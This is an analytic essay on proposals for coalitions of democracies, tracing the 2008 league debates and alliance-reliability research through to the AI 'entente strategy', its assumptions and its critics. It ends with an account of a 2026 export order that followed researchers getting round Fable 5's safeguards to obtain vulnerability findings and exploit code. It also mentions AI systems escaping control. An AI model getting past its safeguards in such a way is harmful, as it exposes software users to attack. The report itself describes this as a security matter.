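Supporters disagreed about what the league was for, and their aims would have conflicted as soon as it held a vote. Neoconservatives wanted it to approve interventions that the UN had blocked, while liberal internationalists hoped it would restrain Washington from another war like the one in Iraq.

In *Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?* (2008), Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace denied the premise that democracies have enough interests in common to act together on most global problems. His newspaper article *An Unwanted League* (2008) added that region, economic need, history and religion shape a country's foreign policy. Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and South Africa disagreed with the United States about intervention and trade and would go on disagreeing inside a league, but a league without them would have little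 substance.

Carothers also used the Community of Democracies as evidence. He thought it was weak because most democracies would not join the United States in overriding another country's sovereignty, though its defenders blamed the few autocracies it had let in. His view gained support a few weeks later, in July 2008, when Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions on Zimbabwe's rulers and democratic South Africa also voted against the sanctions, as Good Authority's *Theory Politics and the League of Democracies* noted.

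In *Minor League, Major Problems* (Foreign Affairs, 2008), Charles Kupchan worried more about the countries a league would leave out. He thought that progress on terrorism, nuclear proliferation and climate change required cooperation from China and Russia, and that a league would antagonise both for little benefit. He urged the next president to build partnerships with rising autocracies instead. Stephen Stedman argued in a brief for the Stanley Center that democracies and autocracies already cooperated well in some areas, and that in others the democracies were to blame for the lack of progress.

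Lindsay replied in *The Case for a Concert of Democracies* (2009) that governments could belong to a concert and still deal with autocracies. He advised starting with modest tasks, such as coordinating aid. He warned that using the concert to contain China or Russia would be the surest way for Washington to destroy it, because other democracies would refuse to follow. The AI coalition that Amodei proposes would start by denying chips to adversaries, which is the kind of containment that Lindsay expected to destroy a concert.

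Carothers and Kupchan were right that few countries wanted a league of democracies. Kupchan's alternative also fared badly. According to Fearon, he favoured either a larger Security Council or a concert of six great powers, including Russia. China and Russia drew closer without a league to push them together, and announced a partnership with "no limits" in February 2022. Daalder and Lindsay had predicted that autocracies would cooperate when it suited them, whatever democracies did.

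### The D-10 and the Summits for Democracy

Rivalry with China revived the idea in 2020. That May, newspapers reported that Boris Johnson's government in Britain wanted a "D-10" made up of the G7 (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) plus Australia, India and South Korea. The ten would support new suppliers of 5G mobile equipment so that none of them had to depend on the Chinese company Huawei, a much narrower purpose than McCain's.

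Britain invited the three extra countries, along with South Africa, to the G7 summit it hosted in June 2021. They signed a statement on open societies, but no D-10 organisation followed. Later that year the Atlantic Council's *An Alliance of Democracies* (2021) argued for a wider political alliance to agree on common threats and coordinate strategy against autocratic rivals, but governments did not create that either.

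President Joe Biden held the summit of democracies that McCain had promised. Michael Fuchs had set out a plan for one shortly after the 2020 election in *How To Bring the World's Democracies Together* (2020), arguing that democracies tend to strengthen and weaken in waves, so each has a stake in the others. Fishman (2021), in *Democracies must band together and look inwards*, wanted the major democracies to focus on repairing their own societies.

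The White House invited about 110 governments to the online Summit for Democracy in December 2021 to discuss resisting authoritarianism, fighting corruption and promoting human rights. Each government chose its own pledges, and nobody had the power to enforce them. The guest list included Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of Congo, all rated Not Free by Freedom House, but left out Turkey and Hungary, which are American allies in NATO.

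The United States and four other countries hosted a second summit in March 2023, and South Korea hosted the third in Seoul in March 2024. The most concrete results came from smaller groups of governments. At the second summit, about two dozen governments endorsed a voluntary code for using export controls to keep surveillance technology from abusive governments, and 11 promised to work together against the misuse of commercial spyware.

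A 2020 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment warned that a club of democracies would create a new division with countries whose help the world needed. China protested the Summits for Democracy, especially Taiwan's invitation, but the summits were probably too weak to cause such a division.

### Do democracies keep their promises to each other?

Political scientists have tested the claim that democracies find it easier to trust one another. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, built a game-theory model in which leaders differ in how credibly they can commit to a future policy, how well they can survive its failure, and how easily they can adjust when circumstances change. Democratic leaders can commit more credibly than autocrats, but a failed policy does them more harm.

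Suppose, for illustration, that democracies keep 90 per cent of their agreements and autocracies 60 per cent. Any leader gains 1 point if the partner keeps an agreement. If the partner breaks it, an autocrat loses 1 point and a democratic leader loses 4, because voters will punish the failure. An autocrat then gains on average from a partner that keeps more than 50 per cent of its agreements, while a democratic leader needs one that keeps more than 80 per cent (4 ÷ 5). Two democracies will therefore sign an agreement, as will two autocracies, but a democracy will turn down an autocracy.

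Leeds predicted the same pattern and tested it against COPDAB, a database of how governments treated each other from 1948 to 1978. Pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies both cooperated more readily than mixed pairs. In *Democracy, Political Similarity, and International Alliances, 1816-1992* (2000), Brian Lai and Dan Reiter compared all pairs of states over that period and found that states with similar regimes were more likely to form formal alliances after 1945. These results only partly support the case for a league of democracies, because they suggest that autocracies can cooperate with one another easily too. The Cold War may also account for part of the pattern, since each superpower gathered allies with governments like its own.

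In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds estimated that states honour their alliance commitments in wartime about 75 per cent of the time. Alan Sabrosky had earlier put the figure at 27 per cent. Leeds's estimate was higher largely because she and two colleagues had checked the treaties to see whether each ally had promised to join the war in question. Leeds also found that democracies were less likely than other states to violate their commitments.

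Even 75 per cent is low for a plan that needs every partner to keep its promises. If three allies each did so 75 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three would do so only 42 per cent of the time (0.75³). Allies may keep trade or technology agreements more often, because promises to fight are harder to keep than most.

Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion about democracies in 2004. They pointed out that elections regularly replace the leaders who made a promise, and that most voters pay little attention to foreign commitments, which leaves room for organised groups that want to avoid the burden. When they examined whether allies had intervened in each other's conflicts, they found democracies less reliable than other states. They suggested that democracies gain the most from formal treaties because their informal promises are worth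 so little.

Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, argued that the conditions that make states democratic also affect how they behave in conflicts. Once their model allowed for this, democratic allies were about as reliable as any others. Alliances formed during a conflict were especially unreliable.

The results support three different conclusions, so a planner shouldn't assume that a partner will be dependable just because it is a democracy. Even the favourable result may not help a league much, because leaders who expect serious consequences for breaking promises have good reason to make few of them and to word them narrowly. A democracy might have an excellent record because it refused the kind of open-ended commitment that a league requires.

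### How democracies voted on Iraq and Ukraine

The largest split among democracies in this period, over the invasion of Iraq in early 2003, came before most of the proposals. The United States, Britain, Spain and Australia favoured invading. France, Germany and Canada opposed it, and Chile and Mexico, then on the Security Council, would not back a resolution authorising it. Ikenberry and Slaughter's supermajority rule would have removed the French veto, but the United States would probably have lost the vote anyway.

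Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 looked like an easier case, because one country had attacked a neighbour that held competitive elections. The UN General Assembly voted on it several times:

| | March 2022: condemn the invasion | April 2022: suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council | February 2025: Ukraine's and Europe's resolution on the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | For | Abstained | Abstained |
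| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| South Africa | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States | For | For | Against |
| All members (for–against–abstaining) | 141–5–35 | 93–24–58 | 93–18–65 |

Brazil, India and South Africa, three of the four new partners Ikenberry and Slaughter had wanted for their Concert, did not join the sanctions on Russia. India had bought very little Russian oil before the war, but by 2023 Russia supplied more than a third of its crude imports. Brazil became a major buyer of Russian diesel. South Africa held naval exercises with Russia and China around the first anniversary of the invasion. Carothers had named all three in 2008 as democracies that a league would struggle to bind.

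All three mostly abstained rather than siding with Russia outright. India's choices also make sense without reference to its political system. Russia had supplied most of India's weapons for decades, and Russian oil was cheap. India cooperates much more willingly against China, with which it has a disputed border, and it belongs to the Quad, a security grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia.

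The American vote in February 2025 was a greater surprise. A month after Donald Trump returned to office, the United States joined Russia in opposing a resolution drafted by Ukraine and its European supporters. On the same day, the Security Council adopted an American text that did not blame Russia for the war. Russia and China voted for it, and only Britain, France, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia abstained. All five are democracies, and all but Slovenia have been American allies since the early Cold War. The United States had taken the opposite position until an election changed its president, which is the weakness Gartzke and Gleditsch described.

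### Where democracies did act together

Thirteen countries have joined NATO since 2000. Most were former communist states, which had to show progress on democracy and civilian control of their armed forces before joining. Daalder and Lindsay cited this, with some justification, as proof that an alliance can change countries that want to join it. But the influence fades once a country is a member. Hungary joined in 1999, and Freedom House has since downgraded it to Partly Free.

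Finland and Sweden are the most informative cases. Both had been stable democracies for generations and had chosen to stay out of NATO, but they applied to join in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The threat they faced had changed while their form of government stayed the same. Fearon had written in 2009 that traditional defensive alliances had lost their point because an advanced state could protect itself with nuclear weapons if it needed to, but Finland and Sweden, both advanced states, chose to join NATO instead.

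Their applications also showed how slowly an alliance can move when every member has a veto. Turkey and Hungary held up Sweden's entry until March 2024. Ikenberry and Slaughter had recommended taking the veto away from NATO's smaller members, but those members still have it.

The 2022 sanctions on Russia came together much faster. Within days the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and others froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They also cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system behind most international payments, and restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia. South Korea, Taiwan and traditionally neutral Switzerland took part, as did Singapore, which Freedom House rates only Partly Free.

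The sanctions were a success as cooperation, although they did not end the war and Russia obtained many restricted goods through third countries. The group that imposed them also took a form that critics of the league had recommended. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) distinguishes clubs of established democracies from coalitions that governments form for a single purpose. The sanctions group was a coalition, and Carothers had called for flexible partnerships of this kind in 2008. However, most members were already American allies or EU states, so much of the group's speed came from habits and institutions built over decades.

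### Technology clubs before 2025

Democracies also set up groups to deal with AI and other new technologies. France and Canada led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, which began in June 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union. Its founding members extended beyond the usual allies to include India and Mexico. The United States held back at first because it feared the group would encourage heavy regulation, then joined partly to counter China's influence.

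The Partnership organised expert groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. These groups produced reports and pilot projects but could not make rules. Members had to endorse the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, but did not have to be democracies. Turkey, which Freedom House rates Not Free, joined in 2022. In July 2024 the members merged the Partnership with the OECD's AI work, bringing the total to 44 countries. Like the Community of Democracies, the Partnership had grown quickly by requiring little of its members.

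The US-EU Trade and Technology Council, which Biden and EU leaders launched in June 2021, had fewer members and involved higher-ranking officials. American cabinet secretaries and European commissioners met about twice a year, and ten working groups covered subjects such as technical standards, supply chains and export controls. On AI, the two sides published a joint roadmap for measuring risks and an agreed list of terms. They also set up an early-warning system for disruptions in chip supply. They did not resolve their disputes over steel tariffs or the regulation of American technology companies.

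The Council was most useful in responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Officials in its export-control group already knew each other and each other's rules, which helped the two sides agree within days to restrict exports of chips and other technology. But the Council was based on a joint statement rather than a treaty, so each new administration could let it lapse. It held its sixth meeting in April 2024, seven months before Trump won the presidential election.

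## What must hold for a coalition of democracies to lead in AI?

Six things must hold for a coalition of democracies to make AI safer by leading. The coalition must form and stay together. It must get ahead of its rivals and stay ahead. Its lead must be long enough to leave time for safety work, and its members must use the time for that. Rivals must then accept the coalition's terms, and the coalition must share its power afterwards. By December 2026 governments had not formed the coalition, and its best-known advocate, Dario Amodei, had changed his mind about how fast its members should build AI.

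The entente strategy would require its members to share their most valuable technology and use it to help defend one another, which is much more than the Global Partnership on AI or the Trade and Technology Council required.

### How the plan changed between 2021 and 2026

The plan predates its name. In its final report, published in March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the United States to build a coalition of like-minded countries around emerging technologies. The commission also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, partly by agreeing with the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of chip-making machines. The commissioners focused mainly on military and economic competition. They cared about reliable military AI,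 but they did not present the lead as a way to gain time to make AI controllable.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and to produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He thought a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would let democracies give up some of it to work on safety at the most dangerous stage. He imagined an inner circle of allies, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, developing superintelligence with the United States, much as Britain and America had pooled their work on the atomic bomb. A wider circle would receive the benefits and promise not to build superintelligence themselves. Once it was clear that the democracies would win, they would offer China a share of the benefits and no interference in its affairs if it followed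 common safety rules.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called the plan an "entente strategy", a name he credited to a forthcoming RAND paper. His coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Isolated adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

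In the same essay, Amodei notes that American policymakers once expected trade to liberalise China and that it "very much didn't happen". A few paragraphs later, he expects AI to favour democracy, because better health and education tend to promote it and because dictators might be unable to censor AI. Henry Rowen had relied on a version of the argument from development, and Bill Clinton on a version of the argument from censorship. Amodei is more careful than either, calling the link between development and democracy very loose. The belief is important to his essay, but his case for the coalition probably doesn't depend on it, since the coalition would rely on its own strength whether or not China liberalised.

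By January 2026 safety had become a larger part of the argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. He argued that denying them chips would delay them by a few years at most, until they could make their own, and that democracies could "spend" that time building AI more carefully. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) aimed for a lead of 12 to 24 months and described the American lead at the time as "at least several months".

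The June essay added rules for members. Amodei wanted them to align their safety tests, coordinate their responses to unemployment and reject AI-powered repression, while each nation kept full authority over its own affairs.

Amodei then reversed his position on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, reported that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and that Amodei had asked Congress to impose a similar slowdown on competitors.

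In early December, Amodei said he would support a pause in frontier AI only if it was verifiable and included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). He called the chances "very low" but added that "we should try" (International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026).

These changes make the plan more demanding, because a coalition that slows down for safety needs either a long lead or a rival that slows down too, while one that builds as fast as it can needs only to stay ahead.

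### The chain of assumptions

The six assumptions form a chain, because most of them matter only if the earlier ones hold.

| Assumption | What breaks if it fails |
|---|---|
| The coalition forms and holds | Countries that make chips and chip-making machines can sell to China, and any lead belongs to the United States alone. |
| It gets and keeps a lead | Democracies have no time to spare and too little strength to set terms. The two sides race neck and neck, which the plan's supporters also consider dangerous. |
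| The lead buys enough time for safety | Democracies win the race with systems they can't control. |
| Members spend the time on safety | Democracies lose control even though they had time to prevent it. |
| Rivals accept the terms | The coalition has to contain a hostile, nuclear-armed China indefinitely, and China has a reason to attack or sabotage it before falling too far behind. |
| The coalition shares power afterwards | A few governments and companies dominate everyone else. Countries that expect this have less reason to join. |

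If each of the six assumptions had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the chance that all six hold would be only 26 per cent (0.8⁶). At 90 per cent each, it would be 53 per cent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the plan could still do some good if only the later assumptions failed. For example, a coalition that led and used its time well would have made an accident less likely even if China never accepted its terms. The plan would do much less good if the coalition never formed.

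### The lunch at Évian

Amodei put the idea to heads of government on 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, when President Trump and the other leaders had a closed lunch with about a dozen technology executives. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relies mostly on anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models, on a chip trade that excluded China, and on countering cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

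Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate. Such a forum depends on far fewer of the six assumptions, because it does not require anyone to be ahead in AI and China could in principle join it.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. An OpenAI executive said other leaders had acknowledged that the United States could take the lead on standards. Neither statement commits a government to follow, and the lunch produced no binding commitments. The lunch also came five days after Washington cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models. Still, Carney's answer was more encouraging than anything John McCain's proposal for a league of democracies seems to have received from a foreign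 leader.

Most of what followed came from companies. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November. None of this created a group of states with obligations and a shared supply of chips.

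### One lead for three purposes

The strategy uses the same lead for military superiority, for bargaining with China and for safety. Time that the coalition spends on safety shortens the lead left for the other two. If it is 18 months ahead and wants to stay at least 12 months ahead, the bottom of Anthropic's target range, it can delay for only six months. That may be too little if making advanced AI controllable turns out to be a hard scientific problem.

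Even the full lead of one or two years that Anthropic hopes for may not provide the superiority the plan needs. To illustrate what a lead could mean, Amodei compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If AI speeds up its own development, a one-year lead may come to matter as much as a three-year lead did before, but the coalition would then also give up more by pausing.

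A delay may shrink the lead by less than this arithmetic implies. Anthropic says Chinese companies stay close partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones. If so, slower American progress would give them less to copy, and they would slow down somewhat too.

Having time does not guarantee that anyone will use it for safety. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the word "safety" did not appear in the G7's 2025 statement on AI. In 2023 the G7 had produced a code of conduct for developers that covered even the risk of models copying themselves. The 2025 statement was mostly about prosperity and adoption, and the main concerns it raised were power grids and people missing out on the technology. Kraus found the same shift in Britain, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in the United States, which dropped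 "safety" from the name of its own institute.

A missing word is weak evidence, and Kraus notes that several of the institutes still tested models together. The causes he describes are more troubling for the strategy. He thinks the Trump administration was a major influence, but France had begun to change its position earlier. In late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose AI, about 18 months after proposing such rules itself. In between, the French company Mistral had become a serious AI developer. A democracy with its own AI company has a commercial reason to prefer speed, whoever is US president.

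Companies inside the coalition would still be competing. A two-year lead over China would not reduce the pressure OpenAI puts on Anthropic. Amodei recognised this in January and wanted a common legal framework for companies in democracies, though he admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. This is a good reason to want the law to set the pace, but it also makes the fourth assumption depend on Congress, which had not passed such a law when Amodei asked for one in November.

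### Why would China accept the terms?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would offer China different terms. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in its affairs. In 2024 Amodei hoped that AI would help dissidents everywhere and gradually tilt the world towards democracy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The coalition he described in June would require its members to give up AI-powered repression.

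There are good moral reasons for that condition. But the Chinese Communist Party might see it as a demand to give up power, in which case no amount of shared medicine or economic growth would be enough. Promising to leave the party alone would make the coalition's offer easier to accept, but the coalition can't credibly promise that while using its lead to spread democracy.

The September essay called for a slowdown and asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. In the first official response, China's commerce ministry condemned the essay, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). This is evidence that China dislikes a slowdown in which it also loses access to chips, but weak evidence of how it would respond to equal limits on both sides.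 In the same week, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting.

China would also have to trust the coalition to keep its side of the bargain once the coalition was too strong to resist. Smaller countries would have the same problem. The June essay promises them benefits, such as faster approval of new medicines, but does not say who would decide how the coalition used its power. Current Affairs, an American magazine, objected that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while providing AI to an American military that had just invaded another country.

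In January, Amodei ranked democracies with advanced AI as the second-greatest danger, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies, including his own. He compared them to an immune system, which the body needs but which can attack it. He wants laws against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and close limits on autonomous weapons. These laws and limits would mainly protect citizens from their own governments. They would do less for foreigners, and a country deciding whether to join the coalition would want something more, such as a vote.

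### Would anyone win the race?

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the plan fails at the third assumption. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), he argued that if the West races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people, China will almost certainly race too. He expects that both sides will then cut corners, and that one of them will probably build AGI before anybody knows how to control it. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

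He proposes that countries develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes, and hold back AGI until its makers can prove it safe. Each country would adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. The United States and China could then press other countries to follow. This plan, too, depends on geopolitical assumptions, namely that both governments will believe uncontrolled AGI would hurt them, and that each will hold back without being sure the other is doing the same.

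Supporters of the entente reply that authoritarian control of decisive AI would be worse than the risks of competing, and that rivals will not stop. Amodei gives several reasons to fear such control. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, whereas AI systems might not. The dictators' subjects might never be able to overthrow them. The leading country could also use its AI to build the next generation of AI, so others might never catch up. Nuclear weapons may not deter such a country if AI can find submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch.

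The strength of this reply depends on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with losing control of AI. Suppose a country values winning at 100 and loss of control at 0. If it races, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone loses control, and if no one does, the country wins three times out of four. If it stops alone, the rival can be more careful, so the chance of losing control falls to 30 per cent, and if no one loses control, the rival wins.

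| Value of a rival's victory | Value of racing | Value of stopping alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 14 |
| 80 | 47.5 | 56 |

Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as losing control should therefore race, even at a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, while someone who thinks it would be bad but tolerable should stop. In both cases, a joint halt worth more than 56 would be better than either choice. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Amodei and Tegmark can agree about much of the danger and still recommend opposite policies. A commenter on Tegmark's post made a similar point, guessing that Amodei considers permanent authoritarianism much more likely than losing control.

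Amodei has become less certain that rivals will not stop. In January he could not see how anyone could convince them to. By December he thought persuading them was unlikely to work but worth trying. This brings him closer to Tegmark, though he still rejects stopping alone.

### Is there a race at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, questions whether the race exists in the form the strategy assumes. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it encourages haste and discourages cooperation. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first. He thought that Beijing was more interested in using AI across its economy, and that Americans who insisted on a race might bring one about.

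Anthropic's paper supports part of this. It describes China's main AI initiative as giving high priority to using AI in the economy and the state. But it also reports tens of billions of dollars in state money for AI and chips, and Chinese laboratories trying to match the best American models. So companies are clearly competing, whatever the Chinese leadership intends. Anthropic also cautions that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Without one, it is harder to say when the coalition would have won and could begin sharing its power.

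US actions probably matter more here than US rhetoric. Cutting a country off from chips gives it a strong reason to treat AI as a contest. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. The answer in the entente's texts is mostly that China would give in. It might instead try harder to catch up, or try to stop the United States by force. Restricting chips, the coalition's main way of shaping events, could therefore undermine the fifth assumption while protecting the second.

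### Is a coalition of democracies too narrow?

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) objects to the coalition's membership. He points out that a disease designed with AI or an AI system that had escaped control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Inspectors need access wherever the danger is, including in countries the coalition excludes. Those countries are also less likely to follow rules they had no part in writing. Amodei often compares AI to nuclear weapons, but Ryan thinks he overlooks the institutions that followed them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections applied to rivals as well as friends.

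Ryan would start with a UN process on how to verify limits on frontier AI. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set testing standards. Eventually, a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Supporters can answer that a small group could begin sooner, and that Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. The nuclear precedent also supports their case more than Ryan allows. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the others promised not to acquire any, so it depended on those five countries' lead as well as on broad membership. Ryan notes that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections early,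 but a less hopeful reader might conclude that they should not rely on having inspections at all.

Amodei's change of mind has made Ryan's criticism harder to avoid. A coalition that only wants to stay ahead can manage with export controls and good intelligence about its rivals. If its members agree to slow down, each needs to know that the others are doing so, and a pause that includes China needs inspections that work between adversaries. The June essay proposed no way to check what China was doing, but Amodei now says he would support a pause only if it could be verified.

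## What if the United States is not the leader these plans expect?

Plans for an American-led coalition tend to combine three assumptions into one: that the United States stays a liberal democracy, keeps its promises to allies, and wants to govern the risks of AI. Any of them can fail while the others hold. A fully democratic America could abandon its allies, and a president who ignored Congress could still take AI risk seriously. As of December 2026, American voters could still vote a party out of power, though checks on the president had weakened. The US government had cut its allies off from the best American models for nearly three weeks. It had also begun to police frontier AI, mostly for its own security.

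### Is the United States still a liberal democracy?

Two of the best-known ratings of American democracy fell for 2025, but by very different amounts.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House total (0–100) | 84 | 81 | Free |
| V-Dem liberal democracy index (0–1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 51st of 179 countries |
| V-Dem electoral democracy index (0–1) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 46th of 179 countries |

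Freedom House blamed the drop in the US score on gridlock in Congress, the president's growing use of unilateral power, reprisals for nonviolent speech and weaker safeguards against corruption. Among countries rated Free, only Bulgaria lost as many points. News reports disagree about how long it has been since the United States scored so low. Freedom House says only that the score is the lowest since it began publishing 0–100 scores in 2002, so the comparison doesn't cover earlier periods such as the years of legal segregation. The United States lost 12 points over two decades, nine of them before 2025, under presidents of both parties.

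V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a research project at the University of Gothenburg. It typically asks five or more experts to rate each feature of a country's politics, and its liberal democracy index combines the quality of elections with the rule of law, civil liberties and checks on the executive. V-Dem describes the American fall on this index as by far the country's largest since 1789. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores for all countries came with a larger drop. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. The American fall would still be large if the experts were somewhat wrong, because even the top of V-Dem's uncertainty range for 2025 is 0.62.

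*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) does not count the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. It still counts the country as an electoral democracy, meaning that its elections are free and fair but the limits on whoever wins them are weaker. The report's measure of Congress's ability to constrain the president fell the most, by a third in one year.

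Freedom House shows a smaller drop partly because it starts from the previous year's scores. V-Dem's scores can also be out of date, since its experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years. When Nord and colleagues called the electoral side of American democracy "stable – for now", the underlying scores still described the 2024 elections.

The political scientists Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2025) went further in *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, arguing that the United States had already "descended into competitive authoritarianism", a system in which parties compete in real elections but the government routinely abuses its power to punish critics and disadvantage its rivals. They based this on how the Trump administration treated its opponents in 2025, including prosecutions of political enemies and pressure on universities, law firms and broadcasters.

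The first national test of that claim was the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, which the opposition Democrats won easily. They took both chambers, with at least 54 of 100 seats in the Senate and about 255 of 435 in the House, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026).

The administration had put pressure on the vote beforehand. America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026), a running log of threats, recorded that the Justice Department had demanded ballots from California and that the Department of Homeland Security had planned to send states lists of supposed noncitizens. Judges blocked both. With no noted dissent, the Supreme Court refused to set aside 20,000 Californian ballots. More than 10,000 jurisdictions run American elections, nearly all using paper ballots, which makes a national result hard to rig from Washington. Trump alleged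 fraud afterwards, but Crosscheck's *Trump’s 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors* (2026) found that every certified audit had confirmed the count. He also wavered over whether to accept the result, and News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) described an Arizona county official telling fellow Republicans that election denial had to stop.

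The United States did not invite observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, so one usual source of evidence is missing. ODIHR (2026), the organisation's election-monitoring office, said it regretted the decision.

The result doesn't refute Levitsky and his co-authors outright, because governments of the kind they describe sometimes lose elections, as Slobodan Milošević's did in Serbia in 2000. But a landslide against the president's party, after courts had repeatedly ruled against his administration, is hard to reconcile with a badly tilted contest. "Electoral democracy with weakened checks" fits the evidence better than "competitive authoritarianism". The new Congress, which sits from 3 January 2027, will also help explain V-Dem's worst finding. In 2025 the president's party controlled both chambers, so outside observers could not easily tell whether Congress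 was unable to restrain him or did not want to.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations, which used it to defend against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

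Accounts of the next few days come mostly from unnamed officials. According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, the government showed Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency, decided it had "proof", and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told him he was making a bad decision.

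The letter barring foreign nationals reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic shut out Americans too because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

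Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including much weaker models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order kept a British hospital from using Fable while the capability that had alarmed the government remained available through other models.

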